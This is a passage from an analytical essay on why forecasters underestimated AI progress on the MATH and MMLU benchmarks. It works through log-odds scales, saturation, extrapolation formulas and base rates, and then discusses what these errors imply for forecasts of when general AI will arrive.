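| MATH | 6.9% (−2.60) | 12.7% (−1.93) | 50.3% (0.01) | 0.67 | 2.61 |
| MMLU | 53.9% (0.16) | 57.1% (0.29) | 67.5% (0.73) | 0.13 | 0.57 |

In percentage points, the actual gain was 7.5 times the expected gain on MATH and just over 4 times on MMLU. In log-odds, it was about four times the expected gain on both, so the crowd misjudged the two tests about equally. The MMLU ratio is less certain, because it falls to 2.5 if the crowd took the record to be 49.8%, as Lifland did.

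When the log-odds of a correct answer rise steadily, the percentage score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. Anyone who extends a straight line from percentages at the bottom of the curve will forecast scores that are too low.

The projection in the MATH paper shows how much the choice of scale can matter. GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion, so making the model 15 times as large gained 1.5 points. If every further enlargement by that factor also gained 1.5 points, reaching 40% would take 22 more, or about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters, the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues reported. In log-odds, the first enlargement gained 0.26 and 40% is another 2.2 higher, so at a constant gain in log-odds it would take between eight and nine more, or about 10<sup>19</sup> parameters. That is smaller by a factor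 of 10<sup>16</sup>, but still tens of millions of times the size of GPT-3.

The Hypermind crowd's MATH forecasts for the four years had the right shape, roughly an S-curve, but rose too slowly. They rise by 0.67, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88 in log-odds, while the record score rose by 2.61 in the first round, then by 0.82, about 1.5 and at least 0.6. Over the whole contest, the record rose by at least 5.5, about twice the 2.7 that the crowd expected. Nearly half of that rise came in the first round, which the shape of the curve does not explain.

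Some later forecasts also look worse in log-odds. In July 2022, Metaculus users expected a MATH record of 88% in 2025, about 7 points below the result. In log-odds, that error is 0.9, twice as large as the crowd's 10-point error on MMLU in 2022.

### Too few attempts

Forecasting the pace of progress requires past results, and MATH had hardly any. The MATH paper lists seven scores, from 3.0% to 6.9%. The team that made the test produced all of them, using only versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. The low scores were partly evidence that people had put very little effort into the test, but it was easy to read them only as evidence that the test was extremely hard.

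A later study offers a way to measure how closely scores bunch together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. Their index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the statistical uncertainty in the gap between them. A value near 1 means that the test can't separate the leading models. The five best MATH scores in 2021 ranged from 5.4% to 6.9%, which gives an index of about 0.87, a level that the study labels "high". But the best of them was 6.9%, so nobody would have said that AI had mastered the test. Akhtar and colleagues call bunching at low scores stagnation, and they note that a new kind of model can end it.

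The low scores also understated what other models could do. Lewkowycz and colleagues measured a score of 19.1% for OpenAI's davinci-002, which in log-odds is 44% of the way from the old record to Minerva's score. OpenAI may have made some of the improvement after the contest closed, so forecasters might not have been able to find this by running a test themselves. There was at least one other attempt in 2021, but it covered only 90 of the problems and changed their format, so its results were hard to compare with the published record.

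Lifland's account of his own errors fits this explanation. He wrote that he had underestimated how many easy improvements were available and how many people would look for them after GPT-3 made language models popular. More people working on a test make more attempts to improve the score, and the low scores of 2021 could not reflect attempts made later.

### How fast scores rise on new tests

When a test has almost no history, a forecaster can look at what happened on other new tests. Lifland said his second mistake was giving too little weight to how often scores on new language tests rise quickly. His example was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which AI overtook people in about a year and a half. He had seen no thorough analysis of such cases, and he was partly following Owain Evans, the AI researcher who had compared MATH with LAMBADA in a comment on Steinhardt's results.

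LAMBADA is a close precedent. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) presents passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. None of the leading language models tested in the paper scored above 1%, so the 7.3% that Evans gave as the starting score must have come from some other method. Within a year the record was 49%. According to *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding* (2019), most later research treated the test as reading comprehension, where the system chooses its answer from the words in the passage. That change probably explains much of the increase.

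The rise on LAMBADA from 7.3% to 49% is a step of 2.50 in log-odds, almost the same as the MATH step of 2.61. A forecaster who had added LAMBADA's step to the previous MATH record would have predicted about 47%, 3 points below the result. The match is this close partly by luck, and Evans suggested the comparison after the result was known.

Progress on LAMBADA then slowed. By 2019 the record was 63.2%, a further step of only 0.58 in about two years, and still well below the estimated human score of 86%. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes a similar pattern on another test, where the record rose from 67% to 86% in one or two months and then took four more months to pass 90%. A forecaster relying on these precedents would expect a large early gain on a new test and slower progress afterwards.

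But people remember the tests on which scores leapt, and a fair base rate has to include the others. In the 2021 contest, the record on adversarial CIFAR-10 rose less than the crowd expected. Akhtar and colleagues studied a broader sample of 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 showed saturation, with higher rates among older tests. They mostly chose tests that developers still use and that have up-to-date leaderboards, which leaves out abandoned tests. They also measured whether a test had saturated, not how soon its first leap came. Their figures suggest that fast progress is common but can't be relied on.

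Allowing even a modest chance of a leap would have improved the 2021 forecast. Suppose a forecaster had given a one-in-four chance to a leap like LAMBADA's, with a median score of 47% if it happened, and had otherwise agreed with the crowd. The forecaster's overall median would still have been well below 20%, but the chance of a score above 47% would have been about 12%. Minerva's 50.3% would then have been near the 90th percentile and inside the 90% credible interval. Evans's argument therefore supports a much longer upper tail but only a slightly higher best guess.

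In general, too many of Lifland's numerical forecasts on Metaculus missed badly because the tails of his distributions were too short, though almost all of his most confident yes-or-no forecasts had been right. He suggested adding a very wide, low-weight curve to every numerical forecast to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of. He also moved his median date for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI reached that level in 2025, eight years before his revised median.

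### Known methods in new combinations

Minerva succeeded by combining methods, so a forecaster who had assessed each method separately could have gone wrong. The MATH paper had tested two of them. It found that training on mathematics exercises helped a great deal, enabling a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters to do about as well as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 130 times larger. That was a good clue to where Minerva's gains would come from. The paper also found that writing out steps lowered accuracy, which was misleading because Minerva's voting depended on written solutions.

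In the Minerva results, PaLM, the general model that Google started from, was only 0.26 above the old record in log-odds. Training it on technical text added 1.66, and voting added another 0.69. The crowd had expected a total gain of 0.67, slightly less than voting alone added.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a review by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of relevant publications. It found no overall bias, because the results were spread evenly across the percentiles of the crowd's forecasts. General pessimism about AI therefore does not explain the low benchmark forecasts very well.

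If computing power grew less than people expected and scores rose more, forecasters probably underestimated how much better laboratories would get at using it. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher on MMLU with the same computing budget. The review also found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were much worse than those made less than a year ahead.

### Records, anchors and old forecasts

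Because a single team can set a record, the number of teams matters. If ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

When many teams compete, at least one will probably make a breakthrough and set the record, but a forecaster who thinks about a typical team will expect no breakthrough. With only two teams, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 19%. Few teams were working on MATH in 2021, so this effect was probably small at first and would have grown as more laboratories joined. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the contest's two vision questions were about records too, and the crowd's forecasts were within 4 points of the results on both.

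Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* examines records in speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Across 25 speedrunning categories, the size of each improvement followed a regular pattern that depended on the number of previous records. A model based on this pattern predicted new records better than a model that assumed no improvement. The approach was harder to apply to machine learning because few benchmarks have enough successive records, and MATH had only one.

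Hypermind showed the current record next to each question, which may also have pulled forecasts down towards it, as a commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* suspected. But this anchoring should have affected every question in the same way, and on adversarial CIFAR-10 the crowd expected more progress than occurred. Nobody has tested anchoring directly by showing the record to only some forecasters.

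Old forecasts that nobody had updated may help explain why Hypermind's medians were still low in the summer of 2022. They can't explain the first-year errors, because every forecast was at most a few weeks old when the contest closed in September 2021. Hypermind's limits on the width of forecasts affected the intervals, not the medians.

### Would a formula have done better?

If people misjudged the pace, a formula fitted to past scores might have done better. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six such formulas. The simplest is

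$$y = \sigma(ax + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y$ is the benchmark score, and $x$ is either a model's release date or the logarithm of the computing power used to train it. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts log-odds to a percentage, so the formula fits a straight line to the log-odds of the scores. Fitting it means finding the slope $a$ and starting level $b$ that best match past results. To forecast the record score, the researchers used only "frontier" models, those that no earlier model had beaten.

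The other four formulas first use a straight line to predict a model's general ability from its date or computing power, then use a sigmoid to predict its score from that ability. One measure of general ability is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The other is PC-1, a single number that summarises a model's results on several benchmarks.

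The team backtested the formulas, meaning that they pretended not to know recent results and tried to predict them. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each formula to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error in percentage points. (It is a root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.)

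| | From computing power | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of 8 to 10 points is nearly as large as the crowd's 10-point miss on MMLU in 2022, even though these forecasts were easier. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, whereas the crowd was forecasting nine months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer periods.

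The formula based on release date and Elo rating was also used to make real forecasts for January 2026. These can be compared with the median forecasts for the end of 2025 in AI Digest's survey and the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Test | Formula | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
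| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula did slightly better than the survey on the first two tests and much worse on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench comparison is a little unfair, because the formula was based only on scores from simple set-ups, and a better set-up can raise scores a great deal. The same Claude model got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the team's basic tools and 62% with the best public ones. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for new models that use more computing power to reason before answering. The forecasts were too low for Cybench and RE-Bench, but not for SWE-bench Verified.

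Nobody could have used this method on MATH in 2021. GPT-3 came out after GPT-2 but scored lower, so only GPT-2 would have counted as a frontier model, and a single score can't determine how steep an S-curve is. Chatbot Arena did not exist yet, so there were no Elo ratings to use instead.

Forecasters had two frontier scores for MMLU, GPT-2's 32.4% from February 2019 and the fine-tuned GPT-3's 53.9% from July 2020. A sigmoid through both predicts about 80% for June 2022, which is 12 points too high, while the crowd's forecast was 10 points too low. Adjusting the sigmoid for the 25% that a system can get by guessing raises the prediction to about 90%. With so little data, a small change to the formula can shift the prediction by as much as a year of progress would.

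By July 2022 there were two record scores on MATH to extrapolate from, 6.9% and 50.3%. A sigmoid fitted to them predicts about 88% for June 2023. Steinhardt forecast 73% and the Metaculus crowd 74%, both much closer to the actual result of 69.6%. They expected progress to slow after the jump, which a formula fitted to two points cannot account for.

### Which explanations also fit 2025

A good explanation of the 2021 errors should also fit the more accurate forecasts of 2025 and the ones that were too high. The table gives the expected and actual steps in log-odds. It splits the FrontierMath forecasts by whether they were made before or after o3's results, and uses approximate medians.

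| Forecast | Expected step | Actual step |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021 crowd | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| MMLU, 2021 crowd | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| FrontierMath, before o3 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| FrontierMath, after o3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, expert panel | 0.8 | at least 1.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Metaculus | 1.7 | 0.6 to 0.9 |

The actual increase in the MATH score in the first round of the 2021 contest would not have stood out in 2025. AI Digest's respondents expected much larger increases than the 2021 forecasters had. The questions in both years asked for the highest score by any system. That form of question may make errors larger, but it can't explain why the forecasts were too low in 2021 and not in 2025.

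There is mixed evidence that anchoring on outdated figures made forecasts too low. In AI Digest's survey, an outdated starting figure for AI companies' revenue probably lowered the revenue forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that some respondents had started from a record of 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%, but the median forecast was still too high.

A misunderstanding of the S-curve may have contributed to that overestimate. Some respondents argued that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. But the curve is steepest at 50%, and o3, at 71.7%, was already past that point. Reaching the median forecast of 88% required a step of 1.1 in log-odds, and the actual step was about half as large. The forecast was closer to the combined result of all the models, which together had solved 87% of the problems that Epoch AI ran, though no single model could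 solve that many. On RE-Bench, a few respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum.

Forecasters had little evidence about new tests, and this explanation fits the most cases. Forecasts were too low when models had solved almost none of a test's problems, as on MATH in 2021, FrontierMath before o3 and LiveCodeBench Pro. They were closer, or too high, after a strong result, as on FrontierMath after o3. MMLU fits less well, because it had a longer record of results and the 2021 crowd forecast was still too low.

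Precedents like LAMBADA also help to explain the forecasts that were too high. The record on Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 8% to 25% by August 2025, a gain of about 1.4 in log-odds. The Metaculus median implied an even larger gain over the next five months, but the actual gain was smaller than the first, as it had been on LAMBADA.

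## What the errors imply for forecasts of general capability

General AI, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. No exam tests for it, and forecasters define it in different ways. But anyone who had badly underestimated MATH and MMLU scores had to ask whether their dates for general AI were also too late. Some people decided they were. Others replied that not all AI forecasts had been too low, or that exam scores are weak evidence of how soon AI could do people's jobs.

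### The case for earlier dates

Cotra argued in Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that more surprises were likely. Forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores had improved by then, but most researchers in the 2022 survey had not foreseen what ChatGPT and GPT-4 would be able to do months later. Both groups in the 2022 tournament also expected spending on the largest training runs to grow slowly, while Cotra expected it to grow much faster and produce another leap in what models could do.

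This is a better argument than saying that people who were wrong once will be wrong in the same direction again, because it is based on a specific belief they had not yet corrected. Events since then mostly support it. AI reached Olympiad gold earlier than the tournament's participants expected. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median forecast from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

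But Cotra wrote that forecasters needed to predict what models could do "in the real world, not just on benchmarks", and did not derive a date for general AI from these surprises. The post also quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Hofstadter changed his mind because of systems that translated well, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry, not because of exam scores.

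In July 2022, Lifland brought forward his forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Before the first contest results, he had given it a little over a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. He raised the chance by 2036 to about 20% and moved his median to about 2050. The MATH result was only one of his reasons. He had also reconsidered his general reluctance to accept early dates and had read the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*. Lifland admitted that his way of turning benchmark results into dates was fragile, since it depended on how surprising the results felt.

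One reader thought that if progress had beaten all the forecasts, general AI would probably arrive sooner than forecast too. But the reader also thought that people who keep misjudging the details of a technology should perhaps rely less on those details and more on how long big technical challenges have usually taken. On that basis, the reader's rough estimate for general AI was 35 years, or 2057, before any allowance for AI's recent speed. Lifland replied that a few results should not change the forecast too much, partly because the 2021 review of Metaculus's AI questions had tentatively found that progress was slower than forecast.

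His dates have since moved a long way, though not always earlier:

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Lifland's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2022 results | Transformative AI | about 2060 |
| July 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| 2024 | General AI | mid-2030s |
| April 2025 | General AI | about 2031 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

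The figures for 2024 and April 2025 come from an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the December 2025 figure, which is the output of a model with every parameter set to Lifland's median. The last row is the range across Lifland and his co-authors. The milestones differ, so the dates are not strictly comparable.

Exam scores explain at most part of the first ten-year change. In the interview, Lifland attributes the move to 2031 partly to METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. The latest and largest change followed a report on the pace of one laboratory's research.

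### Were forecasts about AI too low in general?

If forecasters had underestimated every aspect of AI, they would have good reason to bring all their dates forward. The best early test of whether they did is the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. It offered prize money and had 111 questions about dates from six months to more than six years ahead. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

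The questions covered records on AI benchmarks, computing power, the number of new papers in various areas of AI, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. The crowd's forecasts were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power and papers. They were slightly too high on the economic measures, though chance could explain that. Over all 69 questions, the forecasts showed no bias.

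The finding of no overall bias therefore depends on the mix of questions. Suppose that, on average, benchmark results fell at the 65th percentile of the crowd's forecasts and other results at the 45th. If a quarter of the questions were about benchmarks, the overall average would be 50 and the crowd would look unbiased. If half were, the average would be 55.

Prieto also doubted that some of the other questions measured AI progress. Several were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Some of the fastest did not have the graphics chips that AI developers use. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Overestimating these quantities does not cancel out underestimating benchmark scores.

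When the tournament's crowd overestimated progress, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts had been calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th. The crowd's distributions were therefore too narrow on the slow side as well, which is a reason to widen forecasts of AI in both directions.

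A larger review by Metaculus covers 152 resolved AI questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A critic had called a similar score close to chance. Metaculus replied that these questions were hard, and that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The crowd did better on numerical questions. But the review acknowledges that a good record across such varied questions does not guarantee an accurate answer to any particular one, such as the date of general AI.

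### Who makes the predictions that reviewers collect

Reviews of public predictions seem to support the view that people expect too much of AI. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates 12 predictions about 2025. Nine overestimated AI, and only one clearly underestimated it. The one fully correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI, who expected AI to fail most of a list of difficult tasks.

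The review warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI. This effect can be large. If the private guesses of a big group follow a bell curve centred on the truth, and only the highest tenth are published, the published guesses will be about 1.75 standard deviations too high on average.

Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 came to the opposite conclusion, that almost everyone had expected too little progress and only the heads of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Many of the forecasts in that review come from panels whose members all answered the same questions, so the boldest forecasters could not select themselves into the sample. But someone still chose the questions, and Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, at a time of many new AI results in mathematics. The periods covered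 by the two reviews also overlap only partly.

A detailed scenario is harder to grade selectively because it contains many predictions. AI Futures Project compared *AI 2027* with events and found that, by the end of 2025, progress on the scenario's numerical measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. By July 2026 the estimate had risen to about 75%. Over this period, AI seems to have progressed more slowly than the boldest detailed scenario predicted but faster than the typical panel member expected.

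### How much do four surprises prove?

The results of the 2022 tournament look like much stronger evidence of a general error. The superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to what happened on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad. If these were independent chances of a result at least that high, or at least that early, the chance of all four would be

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \times 0.023 \approx 0.00003,$$

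or about 3 in 100,000.

That figure exaggerates the forecasting error. The product of four probabilities can be small even when the forecasts are good, since four results exactly at the forecaster's median would give $0.5^4$, or 6%. More importantly, multiplying assumes the results were independent, but they shared a cause, better language models. In the extreme case where the Olympiad result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, over 700 times higher.

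An invented example illustrates the effect of a shared cause. Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave a 10% chance to language models improving fast and a 90% chance to them improving slowly, and thought the four results would be independent once the pace was known. The probabilities in the table add up to the superforecasters' probabilities.

| Result | If improvement is slow | If improvement is fast | Overall |
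|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 2.6% | 70% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 60% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 12.3% | 90% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 0.3% | 20% | 2.3% |

The chance of all four results is now about 0.8%, nearly all of it from the case of fast improvement. This forecaster should raise the chance of fast improvement from 10% to 75% after seeing only the MATH result, which in turn raises the chance of the MMLU result from 7% to 45%. Because the results are linked in this way, they are closer to one independent observation than to four.

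That one observation could still matter a great deal for general AI. Suppose the same forecaster had given general AI a 1% chance by 2030. If it could only arrive that soon under fast improvement, its chance in that case must have been

$$\frac{1\%}{10\%} = 10\%,$$

and the forecaster should now say 10%. If the pace of improvement on such tests made no difference to general AI, the answer would still be 1%. The exam results show that improvement was fast, but where the forecast should end up between 1% and 10% depends on how closely general AI is tied to exam scores, which the results do not reveal.

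Other evidence about AI progress has the same weakness. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, collected 71 measurements of the kind that forecasters use, and 52 of them came from METR's time-horizon research. If source $i$ supplies a share $s_i$ of the measurements, the effective number of equally important sources is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{1}{0.542} \approx 1.85.$$

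The record has 16 sources, but it is about as concentrated as if it had fewer than two. Costa does not blame METR for this. The 52 results share tasks and methods, so an error in those could affect all of the results. Costa selected the sample, and other collections of evidence might be more varied.

### Moving the median or widening the tail

A forecaster who has underestimated progress can shift the whole distribution, including the median, or leave most of it unchanged and give more probability to extreme outcomes. Faster progress is in the upper tail of a forecast of exam scores and in the early tail of a forecast of when general AI will arrive.

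Lifland's numbers show how different the two changes are. Take someone who held his original view, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. This person adds a new scenario in which it certainly arrives by 2036, and gives the scenario a probability $w$. To double the chance by 2036, as Lifland did,

$$0.10(1-w) + w = 0.20,$$

which gives $w \approx 0.11$. The new median is the year by which the old forecast had reached 44%. On a straight line between the two stated points, that is about 2056. Doubling the chance of an early arrival therefore moves the median by only four years. Lifland moved his by ten, so he must also have brought forward much of the rest of his distribution.

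The exam results give forecasters reason to take early general AI more seriously, but not to be confident of it. The worst errors came on tests where AI had scored close to zero. Once a strong result had appeared, forecasts missed in both directions. In the Metaculus tournament, forecast distributions were too narrow but had no overall bias. Moving the median date for general AI by decades requires evidence about the work that general AI would have to do.

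### Scores and useful work

Prieto thought the tournament's results fitted the view that AI advances surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, though he had doubts about that view. Later events partly support it. The best score on FrontierMath reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd, who had forecast only 32% for the end of the year. Yet Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or the size of the economy by then, so someone who had known the scores in advance and predicted an economic upheaval would have been wrong.

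Forecasters underestimated some practical outcomes, including AI companies' revenue. Most members of the expert panel that Todd joined also expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Exam scores are a weak guide to usefulness, but the evidence does not show that they always overstate it.

Exam scores also stop at 100%, so they cannot show how much further a system has to go. When researchers replace an old exam with a harder one, forecasters have to relate scores on the two. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and its successor, MMLU-Pro. A one-percentage-point gain on MMLU went with a gain of about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro, but the gains were about equal when measured in log-odds. A trend across both tests can therefore look steady or accelerating depending on the scale, and six systems are too few to settle which description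 is better.

### How people can agree on the scores and differ by decades

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, has no fixed maximum, which in principle makes it a better basis than exam scores for forecasting general AI. But people who agree on every measurement so far can still forecast very different dates for it.

In the AXRP interview, Lifland says people differ wildly on how capable an AI must be before it can replace human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough. In the interview, Lifland says people also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last. Lifland thinks it will, because a system that can manage a 100-year project already has nearly all the skills for a 500-year one, while going from one-minute tasks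 to five-minute tasks means learning many new skills.

Suppose the next doubling takes $d$ years and each later one takes a fraction $k$ of the time of the one before. Then $n$ doublings take

$$d \times \frac{1-k^n}{1-k}$$

years. (Lifland applies the idea to computing power and better algorithms, not directly to calendar time.) The table starts from 14 hours, the figure mentioned in the interview, and assumes that the next doubling takes six months.

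| Length of task that general AI requires | Years if $k = 0.9$ | Years if $k = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 working years | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| No limit | 5 | 50 |

After two doublings, the forecasts in the two columns would differ by about two weeks, far less than the uncertainty in METR's measurements, so a year of new results could not show which forecast is more accurate. The two forecasters' dates for general AI still differ by 45 years if both believe it must handle tasks of any length, but they hardly differ if both think month-long tasks are enough.

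### An exam inside a definition of general AI

Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) defines general AI partly by exam scores. A single system must average at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject. It must also pass a long conversational test against expert judges, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, and solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt.

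The system has to do all of this, so the date is that of whichever requirement AI meets last:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{exam}},\ T_{\text{conversation}},\ T_{\text{car}},\ T_{\text{programming}}).$$

Meeting one requirement early brings the overall date forward only if that requirement might otherwise have been met last. AI had probably met the exam requirement by June 2025, Metaculus's official date for competency on MMLU.

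The crowd's median date for general AI moved later, from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 in October 2025. By March 2026 it had come back only to September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. About 300 more people joined the question between February and October 2025, so some of the change may reflect who was forecasting. People who had long expected AI to pass the exam before it could assemble the car also had no reason to move their dates when it passed.

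Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI. Its requirements include an easier conversational test and a score at the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. In October 2025 the crowd forecast August 2027 for this version, six years earlier than for the stronger one. The gap came from the different definitions, since users had the same exam results available for both questions.

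Even the stronger version may be too easy. Bettors on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the first system to meet the requirements falling short of what the market's creator would call general AI, though only seven people bet.

### The forecasts in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel uses a more demanding definition than either Metaculus question. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional, and most of the panel must agree that it exists.

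In the survey of April and May 2026, as Forecasting Research Institute reports, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median date is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of a date by 2039 and a three-in-four chance of one by 2065. The often-quoted date of 2050 is therefore conditional. The overall chance by 2050 is about

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 40\%.$$

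The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. Linear interpolation between the stated dates puts this in about 2057. The calculation is approximate because it uses medians of separate answers.

The panel's views changed little over nine months of rapid progress. In both 2025 and 2026, members forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology as important as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

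The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

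All six authors now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Several simple extrapolations of recent trends put the arrival of AI that can replace the best researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

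This evidence is about AI doing real research, so it avoids the main weakness of exam scores, but it leaves a similar gap. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR measured only progress towards automating AI research. Many people who expect general AI to take much longer already accept that AI may automate that research. They think the later steps will be slow, for example because developers will need data from other fields, and METR's report has no evidence on whether they will be. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's speed-up.

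In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks an AI that can take over AI research is less than 50% likely in 2027, though not by much. He worries that some people are overreacting, and suspects that many of them are making changes they should have made months earlier. He notes that when growth is exponential, a small change in its acceleration can move a predicted date a long way.

| Forecaster | Time of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
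|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | March 2026 | Four-part definition | September 2032 |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | about 40% by 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | about 40% by 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The last forecast has by far the earliest date despite being for the hardest milestone, so different definitions cannot explain the disagreement. Timing may explain a little of it, because the panel answered before METR's report and most of the year's results in mathematics. The rest is probably disagreement about what happens after AI automates AI research, which exam scores cannot resolve.

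The 2022 tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists, so the answer will depend on his judgement of what counts as general AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters put the chance that he would at 1% and the experts put it at 9%. A yes would be strong evidence in the experts' favour, because they gave it nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the answer is no, the superforecasters will have given that outcome 99% and the experts 91%, a ratio of only 1.09, which would barely separate the two groups.
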